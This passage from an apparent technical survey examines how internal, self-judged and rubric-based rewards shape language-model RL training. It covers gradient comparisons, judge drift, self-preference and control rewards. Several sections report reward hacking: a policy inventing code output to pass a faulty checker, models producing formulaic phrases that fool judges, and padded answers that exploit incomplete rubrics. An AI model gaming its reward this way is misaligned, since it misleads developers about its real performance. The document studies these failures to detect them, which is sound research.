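| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although a true cosine can't. A cosine near 1 allows a larger angle between the updates than one might expect. The lower limit of 0.92 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct corresponds to 23 degrees, and the lower limit of 0.99 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base corresponds to about 9 degrees.

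On Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, X is below the ceiling by more than sampling error. For the Llama model, the correction attributes the gap to noise, because majority-vote updates from different prompts agree less with each other (Z = 0.362) than true-reward updates do. On this account, the majority vote gives the right update direction on average, but a larger batch is needed to average out the noise.

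### Why some errors cancel

Two updates can differ in length or in direction. Wilson and colleagues separate these by writing the internal-reward update as

G_I = (1 − β) G_T + E

where E is perpendicular to the true-reward update G_T. The number β is the shrinkage, the part of the true update that the internal reward fails to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection is R = ‖E‖ / ‖G_T‖, and together they determine the cosine on a batch:

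cos(G_I, G_T) = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

After 20 steps of majority-vote training on Qwen3-4B-Base, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24. The cosine was therefore 0.97, an angle of 14 degrees.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how the errors from different prompts add up. For B vectors with typical length s and average pairwise alignment ρ (roughly, their average cosine),

‖sum‖² = B s² [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

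In Qwen3-4B-Base, true-reward gradients from prompts with a correct majority have an alignment of about 0.022. The alignment of the majority-vote errors is at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. With s = 1, this small difference has a large effect:

| Prompts | Length of sum, ρ = 0 | Length of sum, ρ = 0.022 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 16 | 41 | 0.39 |
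| 4,096 | 64 | 611 | 0.10 |

Unrelated errors thus become small compared with the signal as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. A larger batch doesn't help with errors that share a direction, because they grow as fast as the signal. If a share ε of prompts have wrong labels, and their errors are as large and as well aligned as the true gradients, R stays near ε, or about 0.3 when 30% of labels are wrong.

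Random label flips are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each true reward r of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε, so the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. At a 20% flip rate, the expected update is 60% as long as it would be with true rewards. This factor equals J, which is one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

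### Results for different rewards

Wilson and colleagues compared many rewards on the same rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Rollouts scored wrongly | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 (0.969–1.059) |
| True reward with flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 (0.249–0.323) |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 (0.989–1.006) |
| Vote for the answer with the highest total self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 (0.955–0.984) |
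| Vote for the answer of a random rollout | 18.9% | 0.961 (0.942–0.989) |
| Separate reward model | not defined | 0.982 (0.974–0.991) |
| Intuitor (self-certainty) | not defined | 0.902 |
| Response length | not defined | −0.415 (−0.458 to −0.399) |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they have the same error rate and differ only in the pattern of errors. On every prompt, the length rule marks the longest correct rollouts as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. At an error rate of 31%, this makes the update point slightly against the true direction (c = −0.129). Part of the effect may come from gradient size, since a long rollout's gradient sums over more tokens and is probably larger.

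How harmful a reward is depends on the size of its errors as well as how closely they align across prompts. The reward model's errors are more aligned than the length rule's (0.054 against 0.043), yet the reward model has a far higher c. A benchmark should therefore report c as well as the alignment.

Certainty rewards did worse on the Llama models. After Wilson and colleagues removed the effect of answer length, Intuitor's c was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models, but 0.79 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.76 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the Qwen models were base models and both Llama models were instruction-tuned, so either the model family or the instruction tuning could be the cause. Correcting for length can also hide a problem that would affect training, because developers who train with Intuitor use the uncorrected reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raises Intuitor's c from 0.536 to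 0.959.

Training experiments with deliberately faulty checkers also show that the pattern of errors matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models for 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. A checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove accuracy almost to zero, because the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

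Another experiment tested a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. Accepting such answers on only one side of the correct value lowered the initial error rate but made the outcome worse.

However, unrelated errors can still be harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

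### How this fits with sharpening

In the sharpening theorem, a prompt's own labels make a wrong majority answer more probable every round. Wilson and colleagues find that these labels have little influence in a large batch. With 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounts for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output on the Qwen3 models. These percentages understate its influence because the measure of change grows with the square of the step. As a share of the distance moved, they are about 3% to 6%.

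In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. For these prompts, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the prompt's own true-reward gradient averaged about 0.08. Other prompts contributed 0.075 of this, and the prompt's own wrong label contributed only 0.007. To a first approximation, the update increased the expected true reward on 82% of these prompts.

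The two accounts are compatible because they describe different conditions. Sharpening dominates when few prompts share an update or the same prompts are repeated many times. In a run on one problem, no other prompts can outweigh a wrong label. In the 32-problem experiment, every batch contained all the problems for 600 steps, so a stable wrong majority answer pushed the model in the same direction at every step.

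*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the source of the theorem, also reports evidence that learning carries over between problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately on six problems where the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong. On two other problems, the model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right. These were the same two whose answers had become correct when the model trained on them directly, so they were probably easy to correct.

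Neither account predicts the late collapse. In Ding's model, a small imbalance between problems grows, which suggests how the errors could stop cancelling. Under this model, a c near 1 at the start shows only that the errors are balanced at that point.

Longer runs suggest that wrong labels eventually matter. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with majority-vote labels. Label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. Leaving out the prompts with wrong labels kept training stable. If the errors from those labels had continued to cancel out, removing the prompts should have made little difference. The errors may have started to push the model in the same direction, or accumulated on prompts that were repeated.

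### Similar updates, different results

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward, using the same prompts at every step. On MATH-500, they measured the accuracy of one answer and of a majority vote over 64 answers:

| | Before training | Majority-vote reward, step 20 | True reward, step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 64 answers | 0.747 | 0.772 | 0.845 |
| Gain for one answer | – | +0.237 | +0.262 |
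| Gain for a majority of 64 | – | +0.026 | +0.099 |

Majority-vote training gave most of the gain that true-reward training gave for single answers, but only about a quarter of the gain for the majority answer. At step 20, c was still 1.00 (0.97 to 1.03), so it did not show a difference between the runs. The signed gap between majority-vote reward and accuracy did, growing from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-vote run but staying at 0.09 to 0.10 in the true-reward run.

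The difference in results is probably not due to chance. On the hardest MATH-500 problems at step 10, the paper reports a gap of 0.049 in 64-vote accuracy between the rewards, while two runs with the same reward differed by at most 0.010. The paper nevertheless describes the variation between repeated runs as comparable to the gap between the rewards. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not clearly close the gap, so noise within each batch doesn't seem to be the cause.

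Errors can also add up over time. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the true updates and 0.001 for a random reward. In a sum, an overlap as small as 0.030 begins to dominate after about 1/0.030 = 33 steps. If the cosines stayed constant, the ratio of accumulated error to accumulated signal would level off at about √(0.030/0.400) = 0.27 times its single-step value. The single-step ratio was between 0.24 and 0.64 at the three checkpoints, so the accumulated error would be 7% to 17% of the accumulated signal. That seems too small to cause a collapse, which suggests that the errors become more alike later in training.

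The value of c before training therefore doesn't reliably predict whether training will succeed. For majority voting, c is about 1 on both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the first later collapsed when trained on the DAPO problems, and the second got worse in the weak-supervision study. Intuitor's uncorrected c on Qwen2.5-7B is only 0.536, but in the original Intuitor experiments, training with Intuitor raised that model's average on GSM8K and MATH-500 from 59.5% to 81.2%. Training with rewards from the answer key raised it to 79.0%. Some of Intuitor's gain may come from learning the answer format.

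The comparison can also rank rewards differently than a long training run does. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current policy's majority labels with those of the starting model. The starting model's labels were almost as accurate (33% against 35%) but produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current policy's labels. But Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels from the starting model made longer training more stable.

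### Limits and cost

The training evidence comes from 26-step runs on one model, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The entropy of the majority-vote run rose sharply after step 15, and the paper does not analyse this phase.

The comparison also uses raw gradients, but Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, which can change the angle between two updates. For example, the gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if rescaling gives both parameters equal weight, the gradients become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. To account for this, a developer can apply Adam's current scaling to each gradient before compressing it.

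Leaving out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong also makes the vote look better. When Wilson and colleagues included these groups for Qwen3-4B-Base, c hardly changed (0.985), but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Training includes these groups, so the benchmark should report results with and without them.

The test needs access to the model's weights and true rewards for the rollouts. With 256 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, it computes 4,096 separate gradients, which takes about as much computation as the gradient part of one training step of that size. It usually runs more slowly because the program has to keep the gradients separate. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the compressed gradients take up about 1 gigabyte, compared with 66 terabytes for the full ones. Wilson and colleagues report c only when Z is at least 0.3. Below that, the developer needs more prompts.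 Doubling the number of prompts would raise a split-half cosine of 0.37 to about 0.54.

Correlating the internal and true advantages within each prompt, then averaging over prompts, is a check that takes less compute because it needs no gradients. In Shen and colleagues' example of a wrong majority, the correlation is −0.76. Ye and Benton (2026) used this measure in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* to choose between grading prompts for a judge model. A higher initial correlation usually led to a better policy, but policies soon over-optimised even judges with a reasonable correlation. The correlation also doesn't measure whether errors share a direction across prompts. At the same error rate, random flips and flips by length have about the same correlation with the true reward but very different values of c.

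The gradient comparison is worth including when a developer needs to explain a result, such as a reward with many errors that still trains well, or to choose between rewards with similar reward accuracy. It should cover the starting policy, the checkpoint where accuracy peaks, and a checkpoint after the decline, because no published study has measured c throughout a collapse. If the developer only needs to know whether a reward is safe to use, a longer training run or another random seed is a better use of the compute.

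## Testing self-judgement where there is no answer key

The gradient comparison needs a true reward for every rollout, but tasks such as writing a medical explanation or a letter have no answer key. On these tasks, developers often train with the model's own judgement as the reward. A benchmark can use expert preferences and outside judges in place of a key. It has to test the model's judgement and the grading criteria separately, because a flaw in either can lead training to reward worse answers.

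### How grades become a reward

The method comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt, graded each answer three times from 0 to 5, and was trained with DPO on the highest-graded and lowest-graded answers. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

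After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model to judge answers to 805 everyday instructions. Its grading also seemed to improve, as it ranked 81.7% of held-out pairs in the same order as people had, up from 78.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to prefer longer answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their set-up.

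The wording of the grading prompt affected agreement with human rankings more than training did. Before it was trained to grade, the model agreed with 65.1% of the human rankings under one prompt and 26.6% under another. Guessing would give about 50%, so the second prompt probably produced many tied grades. A benchmark entry for a self-judgement reward therefore has to include the full prompt.

The judge is also a moving target, because each update to the policy changes the judge as well. Let S(j, a) be the average grade that judge j gives to answers a, with 0 for the starting model and t for a later checkpoint. The rise in the average grade then splits into two parts:

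S(t, t) − S(0, 0) = [S(0, t) − S(0, 0)] + [S(t, t) − S(0, t)]

The first bracket is how much higher the starting judge grades the new answers than the old ones, and the second is how much the judge's grades for the same new answers have changed. Suppose the average grade rises from 3.0 to 4.2, and the starting judge gives the new answers 3.5. Then 0.5 of the rise comes from the change in the answers and 0.7 from the change in the judge. The split takes only one extra round of grading, but it doesn't show whether the answers are better, because the starting judge can also overrate the new answers.

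### Testing the judge at every checkpoint

To find out whether the judge itself is getting better or worse, the developer needs pairs of answers with expert preferences:

1. Before training, collect about 1,000 pairs, some written by the starting policy and some by other models, and keep them out of training.
2. Have every checkpoint judge each pair twice, with the answers in both orders.
3. Count a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times, and report separately how often the order changed the verdict.
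4. Repeat the test with a second grading prompt at a few checkpoints.
5. Add new expert-labelled pairs from the current policy during training, because the original pairs won't contain the tricks that the policy learns later.

The third step matters because a judge that always picks the first answer would be right half the time on average, but would never be right in both orders of the same pair. If two checkpoints differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 pairs, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

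Judges do not always improve as they did for Yuan and colleagues. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied the same method to Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. They compared its verdicts with a second internal reward that DPO creates as a by-product:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

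This implicit reward is high when training has made an answer more probable than it was under the reference model π_ref. Over three rounds, the two rewards disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. On RewardBench, the judge was right about 50% of the time, also chance level, while a judge built on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B reached about 60%.

Both rewards were more reliable on the pairs where they agreed, so Zhou, Guo and colleagues trained the model to make them agree and used only the agreed pairs for DPO. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.9%, compared with 10.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The agreement rate is useful because it needs no labels. But the two rewards come from the same weights, so both can be wrong in the same way, and a developer who trains for agreement can no longer use the agreement rate as an independent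 check.

Adjusting for length also changed the result for the instruction-tuned model. Under ordinary self-rewarding, its raw win rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers nearly doubled in length. Its adjusted win rate peaked at 26.7% after the first round and then fell to 24.0%.

Self-judged training can also stall even if the judge hasn't become less accurate. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini grade the preferred and rejected answers that Llama-3.1-8B selected for its own training. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold over four rounds, which left little training signal for DPO. Part of the remedy was to use the initial model's answers as the rejected ones when they scored lower. A benchmark should record this gap using an outside grader, so that the developer can tell whether the training signal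 is missing or wrong.

### Self-preference and answer quality

A judge that prefers its own answers to those of other models may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by subtracting a gold judgement of each answer from the judge's own score. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, go a step further. Let s be the probability that the judge prefers its own answer to a reference model's answer, and A the share of pairs in which its own answer really is better. If U is the average of s where its own answer is worse, and L the average where it is better, then

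bias = mean(s) − A = (1 − A)U − A(1 − L)

U looks like a measure of undeserved self-preference. But a judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replace the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer by another model, keep the reference answer the same, and measure how much s changes:

excess = mean[s(own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer)]

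| Judge and task | Preference for own inferior answer (U) | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Some of the larger models still showed a real bias, although the figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 50 questions. The control is weaker for open-ended tasks such as AlpacaEval, because a panel of other models decided which answer was inferior. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that an apparent self-preference disappeared after accounting for answer quality and for two judges that barely distinguished good answers from bad.

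These results are less reassuring for a training reward than for a leaderboard. Even if the control shows that Llama-3.1-8B prefers a wrong answer 35.5% of the time because the question is too hard for it, the reward is still wrong that often.

Pure self-preference may do little harm in GRPO, because all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy and a fixed bonus for that policy's work cancels out of the advantages. It does harm when the judge compares rollouts with another model's answer, or when a developer uses the grades to compare models. It also does harm if the bonus is larger for the answers most typical of the policy, since the reward then acts partly like a certainty reward. To check for this, the developer can take answers that experts rated equally and test whether the judge's grades rise with the answers' log-probability under the policy.

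### Frozen and updated judges

A developer can avoid judge drift by grading with a frozen copy of the starting model, but direct comparisons so far do not show that this gives better results. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with a reward equal to the log-probability that the judge answers "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct. Accuracy was about the same whether the judge was the current policy or a frozen copy.

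Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* that a model scored higher when its judge was updated during training. They trained Qwen3-32B on questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) written by physicians. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, the model scored 0.446 after training with a frozen judge and 0.486 or 0.500 with an updated one, depending on the sampling temperature for grading. The judge's agreement with physicians did not decline during training, which is probably why updating it did no harm in this case.

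Freezing the judge prevents it from drifting, but the policy can still learn to exploit it. Zhou froze the starting judge and had it grade wrong answers from a self-judged Qwen3-4B policy. The judge accepted 65% of them before training and 89% after one round. Acceptance also rose among judges from other model families, from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. A panel that accepted an answer only when its Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all agreed accepted 55%, up from 44%. An outside panel is still necessary, but it can accept more wrong answers after training even if the policy never trained against it.

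Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method works for school arithmetic because the judge can compare two numbers, but two good essays on the same subject need not match. For open-ended tasks, *Reward Engine* (2026) instead tests a reward against counterexamples before use, then freezes it during use.

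### Rising reward and falling accuracy

Rentschler and Roberts first raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the answer key, and this held across six runs. When they continued training well past the point where accuracy levelled off, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or adding phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

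Averaging the verdicts of the current policy and three frozen models from other families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

This result also limits a reassuring argument from Zhou. The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so if a policy is right 90% of the time, the gap is at most 10 points. Zhou estimates this maximum from the starting accuracy because accuracy hardly changed in those experiments. In the long GSM8K runs, accuracy fell, so the possible gap grew.

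Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by including the true answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly at 1%. They suggest that the true answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. But their loss trains the policy only on its solutions, not on its verdicts as a judge, so any effect on the judge would have to be indirect.

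The logarithm in the reward may be another explanation. Without the key, the judge might give one solution a 99% chance of being correct and another 95%, so their rewards would differ by log(0.99/0.95) = 0.04. With the key, it might give a correct solution 99% and a wrong one 0.1%, a difference of 6.9, or about 170 times as much. The method does not divide these differences by the group's standard deviation, so the 1% of problems with the key could outweigh the other 99%. Standard GRPO does, which would remove most of this imbalance. A developer who uses GRPO should therefore test the 1% figure before relying on it.

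Answers used in this way can't also serve for measurement, and the developer can no longer describe the method as label-free.

### Grading errors and incomplete rubrics

A rubric makes an open-ended task easier to grade by splitting it into criteria. For one response, let g_k be 1 if the judge considers criterion k met and 0 otherwise, and let w_k be its weight. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

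R = Σ_k w_k g_k / Σ_k w_k

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this reward with medical and science questions. The judge was a separate model, so these are not self-judgement rewards in the strict sense, but a self-judge that uses a rubric faces the same two problems. It can grade a criterion wrongly, or the rubric can omit something that matters. The study separates them with two comparisons:

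| Comparison | Held constant | Source of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge and outside panel, both with the rubric | Answers and rubric | Grading errors |
| Outside panel with and without the rubric | Answers and judges | Incomplete rubric |

The outside panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To measure grading errors, the researchers checked every 25 steps which criteria the training judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

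With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward climbed throughout, while the panel's score levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed at 15% to 21% on medical questions and 19% to 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion, treating implied content as stated, or accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim.

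The panel is a better reference for the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, than for the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical criteria graded by experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 80.2. The panel members' scores were between 79.7 and 80.9, so some of GPT-OSS-120B's apparent errors may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, and HealthBench gives separate evidence of its failure, since the policy trained with it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had dropped to 0.277 by step 450.

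Using the better judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when grading without it. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points more complete on a seven-point scale, but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

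The balance of the criteria is a likely explanation. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Under a hypothetical rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, nine for useful points and one for making no false claims, a short, accurate answer with four of the points scores 5/10. A longer answer with seven points and several false claims scores 7/10, even if the judge grades every criterion correctly.

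The 78.4% figure may overstate the damage. The rubric-free prompt instructed the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable, but it directly penalizes the kind of answer that this training produced. The study also used no human judges for this comparison and only one training run per configuration.

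A benchmark should include a preference test without the rubric, preferably with experts who don't know which model wrote which answer. They should choose the better answer overall before they rate accuracy, completeness and clarity, so that the list of qualities doesn't become another rubric. With 300 prompts and evenly split preferences, the win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The developer should also report the result for pairs in which the answers are similar in length.

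Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measurement that needs no panel. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the developer computes their average log-probability per token, ℓ, with and without the rubric in the prompt:

Δ = mean[ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt, rubric)]

A self-internalization gap near zero means the policy would write much the same answers without access to the rubric. In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap could therefore help a developer decide when to stop training. But it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

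The risk increases if the policy also writes the rubric. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model could then choose a few trivial criteria that are easy to meet, and adds a reward based on a reference rubric to counter this.

### How independent was the HealthBench grader?

The best evidence for self-judgement on open-ended tasks is the HealthBench result of Ye and colleagues. Qwen3-32B graded its own answers against the physicians' criteria during training, and its score on the hard conversations rose from 0.147 to 0.500, above the 0.462 reported for GPT-5. The final grading was done by GPT-4.1, which comes from a different developer and did not supply the reward in this run. GPT-4.1 is also much stricter than Qwen3-32B, since it gave the untrained model's answers 0.147 and Qwen3-32B gave them 0.288. Lenient self-grading therefore can't explain the gain.

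But GPT-4.1 graded against HealthBench's criteria, and the training reward used similar criteria from other conversations in the same benchmark. In the rubric study's terms, the final grader tests for grading errors but not for an incomplete rubric. The difference matters because in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score rose from about 0.23 to 0.316 while the rubric-free judges came to prefer the starting model. Ye and colleagues' own results include a similar warning sign. Completeness improved, but the longer answers were less clear and concise, and communication quality fell.

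The result is good evidence that a capable model can grade itself against expert criteria without an obvious loss of grading accuracy. It is still unknown whether physicians would prefer the trained model's answers overall. The method also depends on physician-written criteria, since training on synthetic data gave smaller gains than using the frozen judge with expert data.

Self-judgement may work for smaller models too. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did almost as well with its own judgements as with those of larger models, including Qwen3-30B, on HealthBench and three other open-ended benchmarks. This result leaves the same question about overall quality open.

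### Keeping the judge tied to checkable tasks

Developers of large models usually combine tasks graded by a judge model with tasks whose answers can be checked. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes two separate reward systems. Checkers grade logic, code and instruction-following, while a judge model compares answers to open-ended tasks with a fixed reference answer. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 used a self-critique reward that, according to Ye and colleagues, compares pairs of answers against a limited set of rubrics. Using separate systems prevents the judge's errors from affecting rewards on checkable tasks, but its errors on open-ended tasks still go uncorrected.

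Adding checkable tasks can also fail. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports training a policy against a separate judge and traces 4.6 points of apparent quality to the judge's own output conventions. Mixing verifiable rewards back in did not work because the model almost always solved or almost always missed too many of the problems, and such problems rarely produce a gradient.

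Checkable tasks are useful for measurement even when they don't improve training. The developer can mix them with the open-ended prompts, have the judge grade the answers without the key, then compare its verdicts with the key. The developer should choose problems that the starting policy solves about 20% to 80% of the time. If these make up 5% of the prompts, 20 steps of 64 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt, provide about 500 checkable answers, enough to show a large change in the judge's error rates on the policy's current outputs. A judge that starts to accept more wrong answers to these problems is probably becoming less reliable on the open-ended prompts too. If its error rates stay the same, the developer still needs the experts' preferences, because correct final answers show little about whether an essay is clear or a medical explanation is useful.

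## Control rewards, repeated runs and the verdict

A change in true reward is hard to interpret without other runs to compare it with. If accuracy rises ten points under an internal reward, the model may have learned from the reward, or it may only have learned to put its answers in a box, which almost any training would teach it. To tell these apart, the developer repeats the run with control rewards of known quality, keeping the starting model, prompts, number of steps and sampling settings the same.

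### The control runs

| Control reward | Rule for each rollout | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 if the answer is correct | How much this model can gain in this set-up |
| Inverted | 1 if the answer is wrong | Whether the benchmark detects a harmful reward |
| Random | 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the answer | Gain from training that carries no information |
| Shuffled | The group's internal rewards, dealt out at random within the group | The same, with equally many rewarded rollouts |
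| Format-only | 1 if the answer is in a box | Gain from learning the format |
| Length | 1 if the answer is shorter than the group's median | Gain from finishing before the length limit |

The controls include a shuffled reward because a random reward produces a gradient more often than most internal rewards do. With groups of eight, random rewards are all equal, and so give no gradient, in only 0.8% of groups (2 × 0.5⁸), whereas all eight rollouts often agree under majority voting. If the internal reward lengthens answers, the length control should reward long answers instead.

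The inverted reward is a safer choice of harmful control than rewarding the model's own most common wrong answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the average training reward was 149% higher with those wrong answers as labels than with clean labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on MATH-500 ended 9.0 points lower. But 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were right, and a similar reward raised accuracy by 24 points on one popular model.

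### Why random rewards can raise scores

That popular model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained it for 300 steps with GRPO, changing only the reward:

| Training reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Majority vote of the starting model | 27.1 | not given |
| The model's own wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
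| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format-only | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Results differed for other model families. OLMo2-7B gained only from true rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only from rewards that carried some information about correctness. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, the true reward had a clear advantage even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the other rewards changed that model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

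Researchers have proposed three main explanations. Shao and colleagues point to the Qwen model's habit of reasoning in Python code that it can't run. Before training, 65% of its answers on MATH-500 included such code, and over 90% did after training with any of the uninformative rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, which matches the starting accuracy of 49.4% (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0). If every answer had switched to code and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points to 60.9%. The switch can therefore explain only about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless training also made the answers with code more accurate.

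In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the spread of this habit to clipping, the rule by which GRPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.10 can move between 0.08 and 0.12. A token at 0.90 can fall to 0.72, but its upper limit of 1.08 never applies because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so common tokens, which are limited only on the way down, gain on average.

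The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
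| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Wu and colleagues then trained it on newly generated arithmetic expressions. True rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability. But long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, so the kind of task could also explain why random rewards gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the retrieval of memorised answers in Qwen models to a group of middle layers.

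Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowers the untrained model's score, and that training mostly restored the accuracy the model had without the template, so part of the gain was not an improvement in reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers in this area, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with good prompting. A benchmark should therefore score the untrained model with the best of several prompts.

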